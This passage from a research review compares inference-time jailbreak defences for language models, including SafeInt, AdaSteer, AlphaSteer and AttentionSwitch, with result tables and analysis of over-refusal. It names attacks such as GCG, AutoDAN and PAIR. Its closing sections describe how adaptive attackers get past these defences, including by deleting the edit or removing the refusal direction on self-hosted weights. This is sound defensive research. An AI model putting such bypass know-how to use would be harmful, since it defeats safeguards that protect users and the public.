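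For example, suppose an activation has three coordinates (x, y, z). Later layers trigger a refusal when x is above 3, and z is 1.5 for jailbreaks but 0 for other prompts. If U picks out x, W is (1, 0, 2) and b is 0, the edit replaces x with x + 2z. A jailbreak at (1, 3, 1.5) moves to (4, 3, 1.5), so the model refuses it. A harmless prompt at (0, 1, 0) doesn't move.

Wu and colleagues say SafeInt adaptively identifies jailbreaks, and the example shows how a fixed formula can do this. But the shift is a linear function of the activation plus a constant, so SafeInt shares a weakness with AlphaSteer. It would move a new kind of jailbreak with z = −1.5 away from refusal.

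The edit learns from three losses, two of which Wu and colleagues compute in later layers:

- The classification loss uses a classifier that sorts activations into jailbreak, plain harmful and harmless. It is −ln p, where p is the probability of the plain harmful label. If p is 0.1 for an edited jailbreak, the loss is 2.3, and if p is 0.9, the loss is only 0.1. The same loss also keeps plain harmful requests in their own class.
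- The contrastive loss pulls edited jailbreaks towards plain harmful requests and pushes them away from harmless prompts and from where the jailbreaks started. Wu and colleagues added it because a classifier trained on little data may not draw its boundary where the model does.
- The reconstruction loss is the squared distance that harmless and plain harmful prompts move, so training penalises any change to them.

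Vicuna needed the first two losses at every layer from 15 to the last. For Llama-2, which has had more safety training, Wu and colleagues applied them only at the last layer. The training set for each model had 128 GCG jailbreaks, 128 plain harmful requests and 128 harmless instructions from Alpaca.

### SafeInt's results

Wu and colleagues tested Vicuna-7B on requests from AdvBench, the source of the training jailbreaks, and from JailbreakBench. These are the attack success rates according to a GPT judge:

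| Undefended → SafeInt | AdvBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 90% → 0% | 74% → 0% |
| AutoDAN | 82% → 2% | 76% → 4% |
| DeepInception | 64% → 0% | 54% → 0% |
| PAIR | 54% → 2% | 42% → 2% |
| TAP | 84% → 8% | 66% → 4% |
| Translated requests | 30% → 4% | 30% → 8% |

Each cell covers 50 prompts, so one prompt changes the rate by two percentage points, and a measured rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The reductions are still far too large to come from chance. On Llama-2, SafeInt reduced every rate to zero under the same judge, but none had been above 34%.

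SafeInt was trained only on GCG jailbreaks, so its success against other attacks is impressive. It worked almost as well on JailbreakBench as on AdvBench, which also eases the worry that its classifier had mostly learned AdvBench's style. On Vicuna, SafeInt let through 8 of the 300 AdvBench attacks, while SafeDecoding, the strongest competing defence, let through 20.

Answer quality barely changed. On MT-Bench, Vicuna's score fell from 5.21 to 5.09 and Llama-2's rose from 5.80 to 5.82. Removing one loss at a time on Vicuna gave these results:

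| | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 90% | 82% | 54% | 5.21 |
| Full SafeInt | 0% | 2% | 2% | 5.09 |
| No contrastive loss | 2% | 8% | 6% | 5.26 |
| No reconstruction loss | 2% | 12% | 8% | 4.09 |

The reconstruction loss matters most. Without it, quality drops by a full point and more attacks succeed, perhaps because the edit overfits the GCG examples when nothing limits its effect on other prompts. Removing the contrastive loss has a smaller effect. Six more attacks out of 150 succeed, which suggests that this loss helps but is not conclusive.

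Wu and colleagues also tested the edit at different layers between 10 and 20. They measured the results by phrase matching and found that the edit worked best at layer 13, and generally better at middle layers than at later ones. They didn't test the low layers that Gao and colleagues consider especially vulnerable.

Wu and colleagues measured utility only on MT-Bench and Just-Eval, so over-refusal is unknown for SafeInt too. The reconstruction loss protects prompts like those in Alpaca, few of which sound dangerous, and the training set had no harmless requests in jailbreak templates. In the three-coordinate example, if the template itself sets z to 1.5, a harmless request for a story at (0, 1, 1.5) would move to (3, 1, 1.5), right at the threshold for refusal. To rule out this kind of over-refusal, they would have to test harmless requests with the same suffixes and role-plays as the attacks.

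### Learning the boundary itself

SafeInt learns where to move activations but never defines an explicit safe region. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, do define one. Their method, SaP (Safety Polytope), surrounds the safe activations with a set of flat boundaries. A small learned layer first turns the activation into features f, and each boundary k then sets a limit:

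φₖ·f ≤ ξₖ

If the activation meets every limit, SaP does not change it. Otherwise, SaP moves it a few gradient steps towards the nearest activation that does. SaP repeats this check for each token of the answer. It reduced the average success rate of nine attacks from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama-2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2-1.5B. MMLU scores hardly changed.

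But under many attacks, especially on Ministral-8B, the edited models produced incoherent text. Gibberish can count as a successful defence, so we can't tell from the success rates alone how often SaP restored a proper refusal. MMLU wouldn't reveal the problem either, because activations on its questions may rarely cross the boundary.

A boundary that separates the training examples well can still give a poor direction for moving an unsafe activation back to the safe region. Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network to classify the same activations as SaP, then steered with the network's boundary instead. On Llama-2, the network was 97% accurate and SaP 91%, but SaP was the better defence.

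Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, replaced the flat boundaries with curved ones. They train a small network b that is positive for safe activations and negative for unsafe ones. When b is negative at token t, the method looks for the change u from the previous token's activation that is closest to the model's own change and also satisfies

∇b(hₜ)·u + α·b(hₜ) ≥ 0

The gradient ∇b points in the direction in which b rises fastest, and α sets the steering strength. If b is −2 and α is 0.01, u must be large enough in that direction to raise b by about 0.02 from its value at the previous token. With α = 1, the required rise is about 2. A small α therefore mostly stops the answer from moving deeper into the unsafe region, while a large α moves it out quickly. Computing the formula's exact solution took 2.4 milliseconds per steered token, compared with 140 to 191 milliseconds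 for SaP.

Without a defence, the average success rate of nine attacks ranged from 6% to 51% across four models. BarrierSteer cut it to between 0% and 1.3%. Tran and colleagues used the same nine attacks in training, so these results test whether the boundary works on new harmful requests, not on new kinds of jailbreak. Over-refusal, measured by refusals of harmless XSTest prompts, rose by at most four points.

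To check whether detection alone explained the results, they used the learned boundary to decide when to apply ordinary steering with a fixed vector. This stopped far fewer attacks, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that correction matters as well as detection.

### Is a fixed limit more sensitive than a learned edit?

Gao and colleagues search for ABD's settings automatically, so Wu and colleagues are wrong to say that defences like ABD can't be optimised this way. Wu and colleagues also argue that this limitation makes the defences' results very sensitive to the strength of the edit. ABD's search doesn't penalise changes to the activations of harmless prompts, but SafeInt's reconstruction loss does.

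The argument about sensitivity is plausible but hard to test with the published results. The formula itself is sensitive, since tripling β turned 0.5 into 1.39 in the earlier example. Gao and colleagues also ran the search with several values of w, which sets how much weight it gives to stopping attacks:

| Vicuna-7B | Undefended | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG prompts stopped | 7% | 75% | 88% | 93% | 100% |
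| Plain harmful requests refused | 96% | 100% | 86% | 100% | 86% |

With two of the four values of w, the defended model refused fewer plain harmful requests than the undefended one. Because the refusal rate rises and falls as w increases, the drop probably comes from variation between searches rather than from w itself. Anyone deploying ABD could still get a poor setting from a single search. These results don't show how sensitive ABD is to α or β, and Gao and colleagues don't report results for different values of either with the layers held fixed.

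Learned edits can be sensitive too. Tran and colleagues varied BarrierSteer's strength on Qwen2-1.5B:

| α | Attack success | XSTest refusals | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 23.9% | 27.6% | 55.7 | 24.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 28.0% | 55.7 | 13.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 29.4% | 55.7 | 13.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 60.1% | 50.2 | 12.4 |
| 1 | 0.0% | 76.9% | 37.8 | 7.3 |

The lowest two strengths stop nearly all of these attacks and barely affect XSTest or MMLU, but both cut accuracy on GSM8K's maths problems by almost half. SaP and steering with a fixed vector caused similar drops on this model. On the other three models, BarrierSteer at a strength of 0.01 lowered GSM8K accuracy by less than two points. Going from 0.01 to 0.1 doubles the rate of needless refusals, and at 0.1 that rate has a standard deviation of about 22 points across training runs. SafeInt has no strength setting to adjust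 after training, but its losses have weights, and dropping the reconstruction loss lowered its MT-Bench score by a full point. Wu and colleagues don't report results for intermediate weights.

A rough comparison on Vicuna-7B still favours SafeInt. Measured by phrase matching, AutoDAN succeeded 56% of the time against ABD and 2% against SafeInt, while PAIR succeeded 24% of the time against ABD and 6% against SafeInt. The two teams used different versions of Vicuna and slightly different lists of refusal phrases, but the undefended success rates were similar, so these differences probably don't explain the gap on AutoDAN. SafeInt's advantage more likely comes from training on examples of both jailbreaks and harmless prompts, which lets it shift the activations of jailbreaks while leaving those of harmless prompts in place, whereas ABD applies the same limits to both.

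## Which defences do best when tested side by side, and at what cost?

Undefended, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stops 87.5% of attacks in Obidov and colleagues' tests, 75% in Li and colleagues' tests of DETAM, and about 45% in Zhao and colleagues' tests of AdaSteer. The model is the same each time, so the differences come from the attacks and the judges. Obidov and colleagues include plain harmful requests, which the model already refuses 94% of the time. Zhao and colleagues include enciphered requests, on which it scores zero. (Their table prints an average of 38.1% for the undefended Llama, but the seven scores in that row average 44.6%, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.)

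Converting the scores into the share of successful attacks that each defence removes gives 97% for AttentionSwitch on this model, 93% for DETAM and 85% for AdaSteer. These figures still aren't directly comparable, because each team started with a different set of successful attacks, and some sets are harder to stop than others.

Even tests that look the same can disagree. Zhao and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues, whose teams share three members, both applied these four attacks to 100 AdvBench requests and used GPT-4o as the judge:

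| Attacks stopped with no defence | AIM | AutoDAN | GCG | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdaSteer paper | 57% | 30% | 60% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaSteer paper | 92% | 48% | 58% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdaSteer paper | 92% | 47% | 88% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaSteer paper | 25% | 2% | 22% | 4% |

The 67-point gap on the same model and attack is larger than most of the gaps between defences. Some of it comes from the instructions given to the judge. Sheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to count an answer as a successful jailbreak if it refuses but also gives the harmful instructions, while Zhao and colleagues asked only whether the answer explicitly rejects the question. Each team also selected its own requests and generated its own attack prompts.

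### AdaSteer against six rivals

Zhao and colleagues compared AdaSteer with six defences that need no training. ROSE and Self-CD change the next-token probabilities, and Self-CD does so mainly to reduce needless refusals. The other four are Jailbreak Antidote, Surgical (Wang and colleagues' method for removing false refusals), CAST and InferAligner. Like CAST, InferAligner turns steering on or off for each prompt. It projects the prompt's activations onto safety-related vectors and steers the model only if the result crosses a threshold.

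Each cell in the table gives three percentages: attacks stopped, alarming but harmless prompts fully answered, and the AlpacaEval win rate against the undefended model.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 44.6 / 94.4 / 50.0 | 41.4 / 95.0 / 50.0 | 30.3 / 86.3 / 50.0 |
| ROSE | 79.9 / 90.5 / 2.8 | 45.0 / 97.0 / 1.0 | 50.9 / 81.8 / 2.0 |
| Self-CD | 55.0 / 93.8 / 2.3 | 37.6 / 96.0 / 1.0 | 31.6 / 85.3 / 1.8 |
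| Jailbreak Antidote | 76.6 / 91.5 / 45.9 | 69.6 / 92.2 / 42.9 | 41.6 / 83.4 / 47.3 |
| Surgical | 75.7 / 82.4 / 47.3 | 40.0 / 95.3 / 47.9 | 79.0 / 90.5 / 39.0 |
| InferAligner | 71.9 / 80.5 / 47.2 | 65.9 / 93.4 / 48.8 | 70.7 / 74.5 / 48.5 |
| CAST | 63.4 / 95.0 / 37.7 | 42.0 / 95.6 / 47.9 | 34.1 / 82.0 / 50.3 |
| AdaSteer | 91.9 / 97.9 / 50.0 | 91.7 / 91.1 / 48.4 | 85.9 / 92.8 / 48.3 |

AdaSteer stops the most attacks on all three models and hardly changes the win rate. No other defence is consistently second. Surgical comes close on Gemma but makes no improvement on Qwen, while Antidote does well on Qwen and poorly on Gemma.

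Much of AdaSteer's lead comes from enciphered requests. On Llama it stopped 82% of them, while Surgical stopped 10% and InferAligner and CAST stopped none. Some of that gap may come from the judge's question, which penalises garbled replies. Without the enciphered requests, AdaSteer's lead over Surgical on Llama falls from 16 points to 7 (93.5% against 86.7%). On Gemma, Surgical moves slightly ahead, with 89.8% against 87.7%, although its answers to ordinary requests are worse.

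AdaSteer still led on Qwen when cipher attacks were excluded, stopping 92% of attacks on average, while the best rival stopped 77%. The largest difference was on ReNeLLM, where AdaSteer stopped 96% of attacks and no rival stopped more than 11%. But AdaSteer answered fewer harmless prompts on Qwen than any other defence.

Testing each rival at a single setting isn't very fair, since most of these methods can trade safety against utility. Zhao and colleagues partly dealt with this by trying other settings for Antidote and Surgical on Llama, and AdaSteer still had a better trade-off than either.

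### AlphaSteer's comparison and the rivals that changed places

Sheng and colleagues used the same three models and six of the same attacks, but replaced translated requests with PAIR. The defences they compared against include Circuit Breakers, which fine-tunes small added weight matrices to shift the model's activations on harmful content away from the original ones. It changes the weights, so it isn't an inference-time edit.

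Each cell below gives the share of attacks stopped and a utility score. The utility score averages the share of XSTest prompts answered, the AlpacaEval win rate and the accuracy on each of two sets of 100 maths problems.

| Attacks stopped / utility | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 48.0 / 67.1 | 20.6 / 77.6 | 24.7 / 63.8 |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 76.9 / 64.0 | 47.1 / 63.9 | 43.9 / 53.4 |
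| Surgical | 82.8 / 59.3 | 80.3 / 53.5 | 42.1 / 59.2 |
| CAST | 80.6 / 30.2 | 67.3 / 30.1 | 73.0 / 25.3 |
| Circuit Breakers | 84.4 / 43.6 | 86.6 / 33.9 | 70.1 / 58.4 |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9 / 67.3 | 97.3 / 75.9 | 98.2 / 62.4 |

AlphaSteer comes first on both measures on every model, usually by a wide margin. (The averages for Antidote and Surgical on Gemma appear to be higher than their individual attack scores would give, but correcting that would only widen the gap.)

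The rival defences' scores are less trustworthy, because two papers rank CAST and Surgical in opposite orders on Gemma-2. In the AdaSteer paper by Zhao and colleagues, Surgical stopped 79% of attacks and CAST stopped 34%. In the AlphaSteer paper by Sheng and colleagues, Surgical stopped 42% and CAST stopped 73%.

CAST probably did better in the AlphaSteer paper because the two teams set it up differently. Sheng and colleagues' version, which made the models fail every maths problem, probably also triggered much more readily on jailbreaks. Easier attacks can't explain the improvement. On the six attacks both teams used, CAST's average rose from 39% to 79%, even though the undefended Gemma did worse in the AlphaSteer paper (26% against 35%). Surgical's setup can also vary, because each team has to decide how strongly to push the model towards refusal.

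AdaSteer isn't among AlphaSteer's rivals, but in Canesse and colleagues' tests of both, neither was clearly the better choice across models.

### AttentionSwitch, DDPO and ASGuard

Obidov and colleagues compare defences across five models, nine kinds of harmful prompt and two sizes of training set, 30 and 120 examples. Half the training examples are harmless, and the other half are plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG prompts. The other six kinds of harmful prompt do not appear in training.

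The strongest competing inference-time defence, DDPO (dynamic deep prompt optimisation), comes from mostly the same team. It learns a defensive embedding, a vector that acts like an extra token, and appends it to the input of one intermediate layer.

The table gives averages over the five models. Results with 30 training examples are before the slash, and results with 120 are after it. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, and LoRA fine-tuning trains small added matrices.

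| | Attacks stopped | Ordinary instructions answered | XSTest prompts refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.2% | 99.1% | 8.6% | 57.7 |
| AttentionSwitch | 96.6 / 99.1% | 97.7 / 96.8% | 10.1 / 13.0% | 57.7 / 57.7 |
| DDPO | 96.0 / 97.3% | 91.2 / 95.6% | 12.2 / 9.3% | 55.4 / 54.6 |
| ASGuard | 79.5 / 85.6% | 97.8 / 93.2% | 11.7 / 16.9% | 57.5 / 57.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 96.1 / 98.7% | 24.6 / 25.6% | 81.6 / 83.8% | 32.4 / 32.2 |
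| LoRA fine-tuning | 95.6 / 88.0% | 67.6 / 61.1% | 32.7 / 40.8% | 41.8 / 25.9 |

With 30 examples, AttentionSwitch and DDPO stop about the same share of attacks, but AttentionSwitch preserves more ordinary answers. With 120 examples, AttentionSwitch stops slightly more attacks, but DDPO refuses fewer harmless XSTest prompts. DDPO's lower MMLU average comes almost entirely from Llama-3.1, where the score fell from 53.1 to 34.3 with 120 examples. On the other four models, the score rose by nearly a point on average, so an operator who isn't using Llama-3.1 might reasonably prefer DDPO.

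The averages also don't show that AttentionSwitch is weaker when data is scarce. With 30 examples, about a quarter of human-written jailbreaks still worked on DeepSeek-7B and OpenChat-3.5. DDPO stopped more of them on both models, especially on DeepSeek, where it stopped 89% compared with AttentionSwitch's 73%. With 120 examples, AttentionSwitch stopped 99% of them on DeepSeek and 94% on OpenChat.

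With 30 examples, ASGuard barely raised the share of attacks stopped on two of the models, from 61.7% to 62.1% on DeepSeek and from 77.8% to 78.4% on Vicuna-13B. Park and colleagues designed it to repair a model's weakness to one known attack, which may be why it struggles with nine kinds of harmful prompt after training on five examples from each of three. With 120 examples, it stopped 98% of attacks on OpenChat, but the model then answered only 71% of ordinary instructions.

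### Is fine-tuning on so few examples a fair rival?

Full fine-tuning stops 96.1% of attacks in this test, almost as many as AttentionSwitch, but it leaves most of the models unable to answer most ordinary instructions. With 30 examples, four of the five models answered only 0.4% to 14% of these instructions, and OpenChat refused every XSTest prompt. The 96.1% is weak evidence that fine-tuning is a useful defence, because a model that refuses everything also stops every attack.

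The damage looks like the result of overly aggressive training, and the small dataset probably isn't the main reason. Going from 30 examples to 120 hardly helped the four damaged models, and it made the fifth, Gemma-3-27B, worse. That model answered 96% of ordinary instructions after fine-tuning on 30 examples and 70% after fine-tuning on 120. Both versions went through the data eight times, so the larger set meant about four times as much training. The undefended models answer 99% of ordinary instructions, so a lower learning rate or fewer passes should have given a result in between. Obidov and colleagues report tuning their settings on a validation set that included harmless prompts, which makes their choice of settings harder to understand.

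The MMLU scores of the fine-tuned models are also odd. After LoRA fine-tuning on 120 examples, Llama-3.1 answered 93% of ordinary instructions and refused only 5% of XSTest prompts, but scored 24.4 on MMLU, about what guessing would give. A model that had lost nearly all its knowledge probably would not follow instructions so well. The training may instead have changed the format of its answers so that the MMLU scoring code could not parse them correctly.

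Sheng and colleagues got a very different result when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1 to refuse, using the same amount of data as AlphaSteer (about 14,000 harmless and 2,000 malicious prompts). The fine-tuned model still worked and answered 90% of XSTest prompts. Fine-tuning again did worse, but this time because it stopped only 69% of attacks, compared with AlphaSteer's 92%. Its AlpacaEval win rate was also lower, at 31% compared with 48%.

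More specialised training can do better than inference-time editing. Assogba and colleagues compared CC-Delta, their sparse-autoencoder method, with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations during training and teaches it to answer safely anyway. On Llama-3.1, CC-Delta reached similar safety with better utility. On the other three models, latent adversarial training reached higher safety, but it used about twice as much training data, and operators cannot adjust its strength afterwards.

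The same comparison underrates Circuit Breakers. Assogba and colleagues include fluency in their utility score, and Circuit Breakers scored close to zero for fluency on three of the four models. But they measured fluency on answers to plain harmful requests, which Circuit Breakers blocks by making the model's output incoherent, so the low scores aren't evidence that it damages ordinary answers. The AlphaSteer paper has better evidence of that damage, since Llama's accuracy on school maths fell from 81% to 48% with Circuit Breakers.

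Inference-time edits seem to work better than simple fine-tuning when only a few dozen examples are available. It is much less clear whether they beat well-tuned safety training with plenty of data.

### Setup and running time

Most of these defences are quick to set up. Obidov and colleagues timed training with 30 examples on a server with two A100 GPUs:

| | Training time, 30 examples | Training time, 120 examples | Time per answer |
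|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | – | – | 197 ms |
| DDPO | 37 s | 160 s | 227 ms |
| AttentionSwitch | 63 s | 295 s | 202 ms |
| ASGuard | 75 s | 331 s | 202 ms |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 107 s | 437 s | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 153 s | 617 s | – |

The times per answer are averages over the five models, for answers of up to 128 tokens. AttentionSwitch appears to add about 3%, but the measurements aren't precise enough to confirm this. On Gemma-3-27B, the version trained on 30 examples took 587 ms and the version trained on 120 took 646 ms, although both rescale the same number of heads. The fully fine-tuned Gemma was measured as 2.5% faster than the undefended one, although both run the same computation.

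DDPO increases the time per answer by 15% on average and slows small models the most. DeepSeek-7B went from 60 ms to 95 ms, while the 27-billion-parameter Gemma hardly slowed down.

The delay CC-Delta adds depends on the implementation. Passing every activation through the autoencoder adds 0.9 to 2.2 milliseconds per token. Because the edit reduces to adding one fixed vector, an operator can instead compute that vector in advance and add it in less than 0.08 milliseconds.

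A similar shortcut exists for AlphaSteer, although Sheng and colleagues describe its edit as a full matrix multiplication. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, this adds roughly 8% to the work of each edited layer. But every column of the target matrix R is the same refusal vector r, so R can be written as r1ᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones. Substituting this into the closed-form solution gives

Δ = ruᵀ, so Δh = (u·h)r

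for some fixed vector u. The operator can store r and u, which have 4,096 numbers each, and replace the matrix multiplication with one dot product and one vector addition. That makes AlphaSteer about as cheap to run as CAST. It also shows that AlphaSteer always pushes along a single direction and varies only the strength, much as AdaSteer does if its software follows the published formula.

The published setup times probably understate the work involved, because an operator also has to collect the prompts, choose the layers and tune the strength for each model. Sheng and colleagues calculate that CAST takes the most compute to fit of the steering methods, since it searches over layers and thresholds.

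### The main methods together

The figures in this table come from each method's own paper, with the value before the defence to the left of each arrow. The papers use different models and tests, so the figures show each defence's drawbacks in its own paper's tests but can't be used to rank the defences. A blank cell means there is no comparable figure.

| Defence | Where and when it acts | What fitting requires | Refusals of alarming but harmless prompts | Ordinary ability | Added time |
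|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETAM | Attention weights in chosen heads; first five answer tokens | Refused and answered jailbreaks; statistics only | XSTest 32% → 66% (Llama-2-7B) | Instruction following 29.4% → 26.6% | About double, with a separate prompt to find the request |
| Attention Sharpening | Attention weights in all heads; every answer token | One temperature per model | | AlpacaEval 86.8% → 84.4% (Llama-3.1-8B) | |
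| ASGuard, scaling only | Outputs of chosen heads; every token | Past-tense attacks paired with refusals; gradient training | OR-Bench-Hard 29% → 66% (Llama-3.1-8B) | MMLU 68.2 → 64.3 | None once merged into the weights |
| AttentionSwitch | Outputs of 20% of heads; prompt tokens | 30 examples, including human-written and GCG jailbreaks; gradient training | XSTest 8.6% → 10.1% (five models) | MMLU 57.7 → 57.7 | About 3% |
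| Jailbreak Antidote | 5% of an activation's entries; last token | Harmful and benign prompts; principal components | | AlpacaEval 50% → 51.9% (Llama-3.1-8B) | Almost none |
| CC-Delta | Activations at one layer; every token | 2,020 prompt pairs from five jailbreak templates; statistical tests | Rise with steering strength (OR-Bench) | MMLU down by under 3 points, instruction following by 7 to 9 | Under 0.08 ms per token |
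| CAST | Activations; answer tokens, after one check of the prompt | 4,050 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, no jailbreaks; search | | Refusals of ordinary instructions 1.0% → 2.4% (Hermes 2 Pro) | |
| AdaSteer | Activations at all layers; every token | 15 prompts of each of three kinds, tuning on four jailbreak templates | XSTest and OKTest 6% → 2% (Llama-3.1-8B) | AlpacaEval 50% → 50% | Low |
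| AlphaSteer | Activations in middle layers | About 14,000 harmless and 2,000 malicious prompts; exact solution | XSTest 8% → 9% (Llama-3.1-8B) | AlpacaEval 50% → 48.1% | |
| ABD | Every coordinate it selects, in a few layers | 400 harmful requests and a GCG suffix; search | | Just-Eval 3.28 → 3.33 (Vicuna-7B) | 0.01 s per query |
| SafeInt | Activation at layer 12; last prompt token | 384 prompts, a third of them GCG jailbreaks; gradient training | | MT-Bench 5.21 → 5.09 (Vicuna-7B) | |
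| BarrierSteer | Activations; answer tokens | The same nine attacks as the test; gradient training | XSTest up by 4 points at most (four models) | GSM8K 24.9% → 13.0% (Qwen2-1.5B), under 2 points on the others | 2.4 ms per steered token |

### Patterns across the comparisons

In all three comparisons, the paper's own new method stops the most attacks on average. The swings in CAST's and Surgical's scores are a reason for some caution about this result. A team knows its own method best and has the most reason to tune it well, so the rival defences may be performing well below their potential. Each team's scores for its own method are probably a fair guide to what that defence can do under those attacks, but the size of its lead is not a fair guide to how much better it is than its rivals.

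Over-refusal seems to depend heavily on whether a defence is fitted using harmless prompts. DETAM chooses its heads using only jailbreaks, and ASGuard's scaling stage trains only on harmful prompts. Both more than doubled refusals of harmless requests. AttentionSwitch, AdaSteer, AlphaSteer and BarrierSteer all use harmless examples, and with them refusals of harmless requests either fell or rose by at most four points. This isn't conclusive because the models and tests differ, but AlphaSteer also over-refused more when its harmless sample was smaller.

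The three best defences also vary the strength of their edit from prompt to prompt. CAST and InferAligner adapt to each prompt by switching steering on or off, but their results are much less consistent, so adapting to the prompt isn't enough by itself.

The choice of model affects how much a comparison can reveal, because a high score may owe little to the defence if the model already resists most attacks. In Obidov and colleagues' tests with 30 examples, every defence stopped at least 92% of attacks on Gemma-3-27B, which stopped 86% undefended. On OpenChat, which stopped 43% undefended, ASGuard stopped 75% and AttentionSwitch stopped 92%.

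None of the three comparisons ranks a steering method against one that edits attention heads. Some pairs can be roughly compared through a shared baseline. DETAM and SafeInt were both tested against SafeDecoding on a Vicuna model. DETAM let through 66% fewer attacks than SafeDecoding, and SafeInt 60% fewer. These results are close, but the attacks, judges and model sizes differed. A difference in over-refusal could easily make one the better choice, since DETAM's rate is high on Llama-2 and SafeInt's is unknown.

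## Do the defences hold when the attacker adapts to them?

Researchers often test a defence by replaying jailbreak prompts that they prepared against the undefended model. This tends to overstate the protection. Almost any change to the model's computation can stop a GCG suffix from working, for example. Another suffix might work just as well on the edited model, but replaying old prompts doesn't involve searching for one.

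A replay also gives the attacker only one try per request. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts at the same request aren't independent, so this is only an illustration, but a defence that stops 99% of replayed prompts could still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. An adaptive attack tests for this by searching for prompts that get past the defended model.

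### Three kinds of attacker

The least informed attacker only sends prompts and reads the replies, as in PAIR. Because the defence affects the replies, an attacker who keeps revising the prompt adapts to the defence without knowing it exists.

A better-informed attacker knows the model's weights and the defence's settings, such as its chosen heads, vectors and thresholds. They can search for jailbreaks on a private copy of the defended model for as long as they like. The adaptive GCG test by Obidov and colleagues assumes such an attacker, because computing gradients through the defence requires its learned settings.

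An attacker who runs the model on their own hardware can delete the edit, and can also remove the refusal direction. Park and colleagues describe merging a fixed scaling into the weights, which leaves no separate edit to delete. But this offers little protection if the original weights are public, and it doesn't stop the attacker from changing the merged weights. The adaptive tests of AttentionSwitch, SafeInt and JBShield cover only attackers who can attack only through prompts.

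### AttentionSwitch, DDPO and ASGuard

Obidov and colleagues ran GCG and PAIR against the defended versions of five models, with 235 prompts for each combination of model, attack and defence. They trained all the defences on 15 plain harmful requests and 15 harmless ones, with no jailbreaks. The table gives the share of attacks stopped, with GCG before the slash and PAIR after it. The fixed-prompt results come from a separate test of AttentionSwitch with the same kind of training data.

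| GCG / PAIR | Undefended | AttentionSwitch, fixed prompts | AttentionSwitch, adaptive | DDPO, adaptive | ASGuard, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.6 / 71.5% | 97.9 / 98.3% | 98.3 / 78.3% | 95.3 / 73.2% | 91.1 / 68.9% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 58.3 / 37.9% | 92.8 / 84.7% | 71.5 / 72.3% | 67.2 / 66.4% | 60.0 / 38.7% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 35.3 / 30.2% | 94.5 / 89.4% | 87.7 / 75.3% | 79.1 / 70.6% | 62.6 / 51.5% |
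| Vicuna-13B | 71.9 / 47.2% | 95.3 / 99.1% | 90.2 / 92.3% | 87.2 / 76.6% | 73.6 / 46.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 91.5 / 57.9% | 97.4 / 97.4% | 97.0 / 89.4% | 97.4 / 81.3% | 94.5 / 69.8% |
| Average | 69.5 / 48.9% | 95.6 / 93.8% | 88.9 / 81.5% | 85.3 / 73.6% | 76.3 / 55.1% |

Across both attacks, AttentionSwitch stopped 85.2% of adaptive attempts, DDPO 79.5% and ASGuard 65.7%, compared with 59.2% for the undefended models. AttentionSwitch still clearly helps, but it stopped 94.7% of fixed GCG and PAIR prompts. The share of attacks that got past it almost tripled, from 5.3% to 14.8%, when the attacker adapted.

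AttentionSwitch cut the number of successful attacks by about 87% when the prompts were fixed and by 64% when the attacker adapted. The adaptive attacks used either GCG, which needed the defence's settings, or PAIR, which saw only the replies. The reduction was 64% for each, so keeping the settings secret would probably not have helped much here.

The averages include some poor results. AttentionSwitch's lowest score was 71.5%, against adaptive GCG on DeepSeek-7B. Its result on Llama-3.1 under PAIR may be more worrying, because the fixed test didn't reveal the weakness. AttentionSwitch stopped 98.3% of the fixed PAIR prompts but only 78.3% of the adaptive ones. The undefended model already stopped 71.5%, so the defence removed only about a quarter of the successful attacks. Each score has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so even that improvement is uncertain.

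ASGuard did little better than no defence, and under PAIR it scored slightly below the undefended model on Llama-3.1 and Vicuna. The test put ASGuard at a disadvantage because the method is meant for one known attack and the training data contained no attacks. ASGuard had also done little for DeepSeek and Vicuna against fixed prompts, so its low scores against adaptive attacks don't show that attackers learned to bypass it.

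Obidov and colleagues don't say how many search steps or rewrites they allowed, and the GCG search seems to have been modest. It succeeded against the undefended Vicuna-13B only 28% of the time, compared with 78% in the tests of *JBShield* (2025), another defence that edits activations. The two sets of tests used different harmful requests and judges, but a more thorough search could well lower all the scores in the table. Obidov and colleagues also developed both AttentionSwitch and DDPO, so an outside team might search harder for weaknesses in them.

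### SafeInt against live attacks

Wu and colleagues ran GCG and AutoDAN against Vicuna-7B with SafeInt installed, allowing the attacker to know about the defence and access the defended model. According to the GPT judge, adaptive GCG never succeeded, and adaptive AutoDAN succeeded on none of the AdvBench requests and 6% of the JailbreakBench requests. The highest success rate measured by phrase matching was 8%.

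These rates are almost the same as with fixed prompts, where AutoDAN succeeded 2% of the time on AdvBench and 4% on JailbreakBench. Each difference is one or two prompts out of 50. The attacker seems to have gained nothing from access to the defended model.

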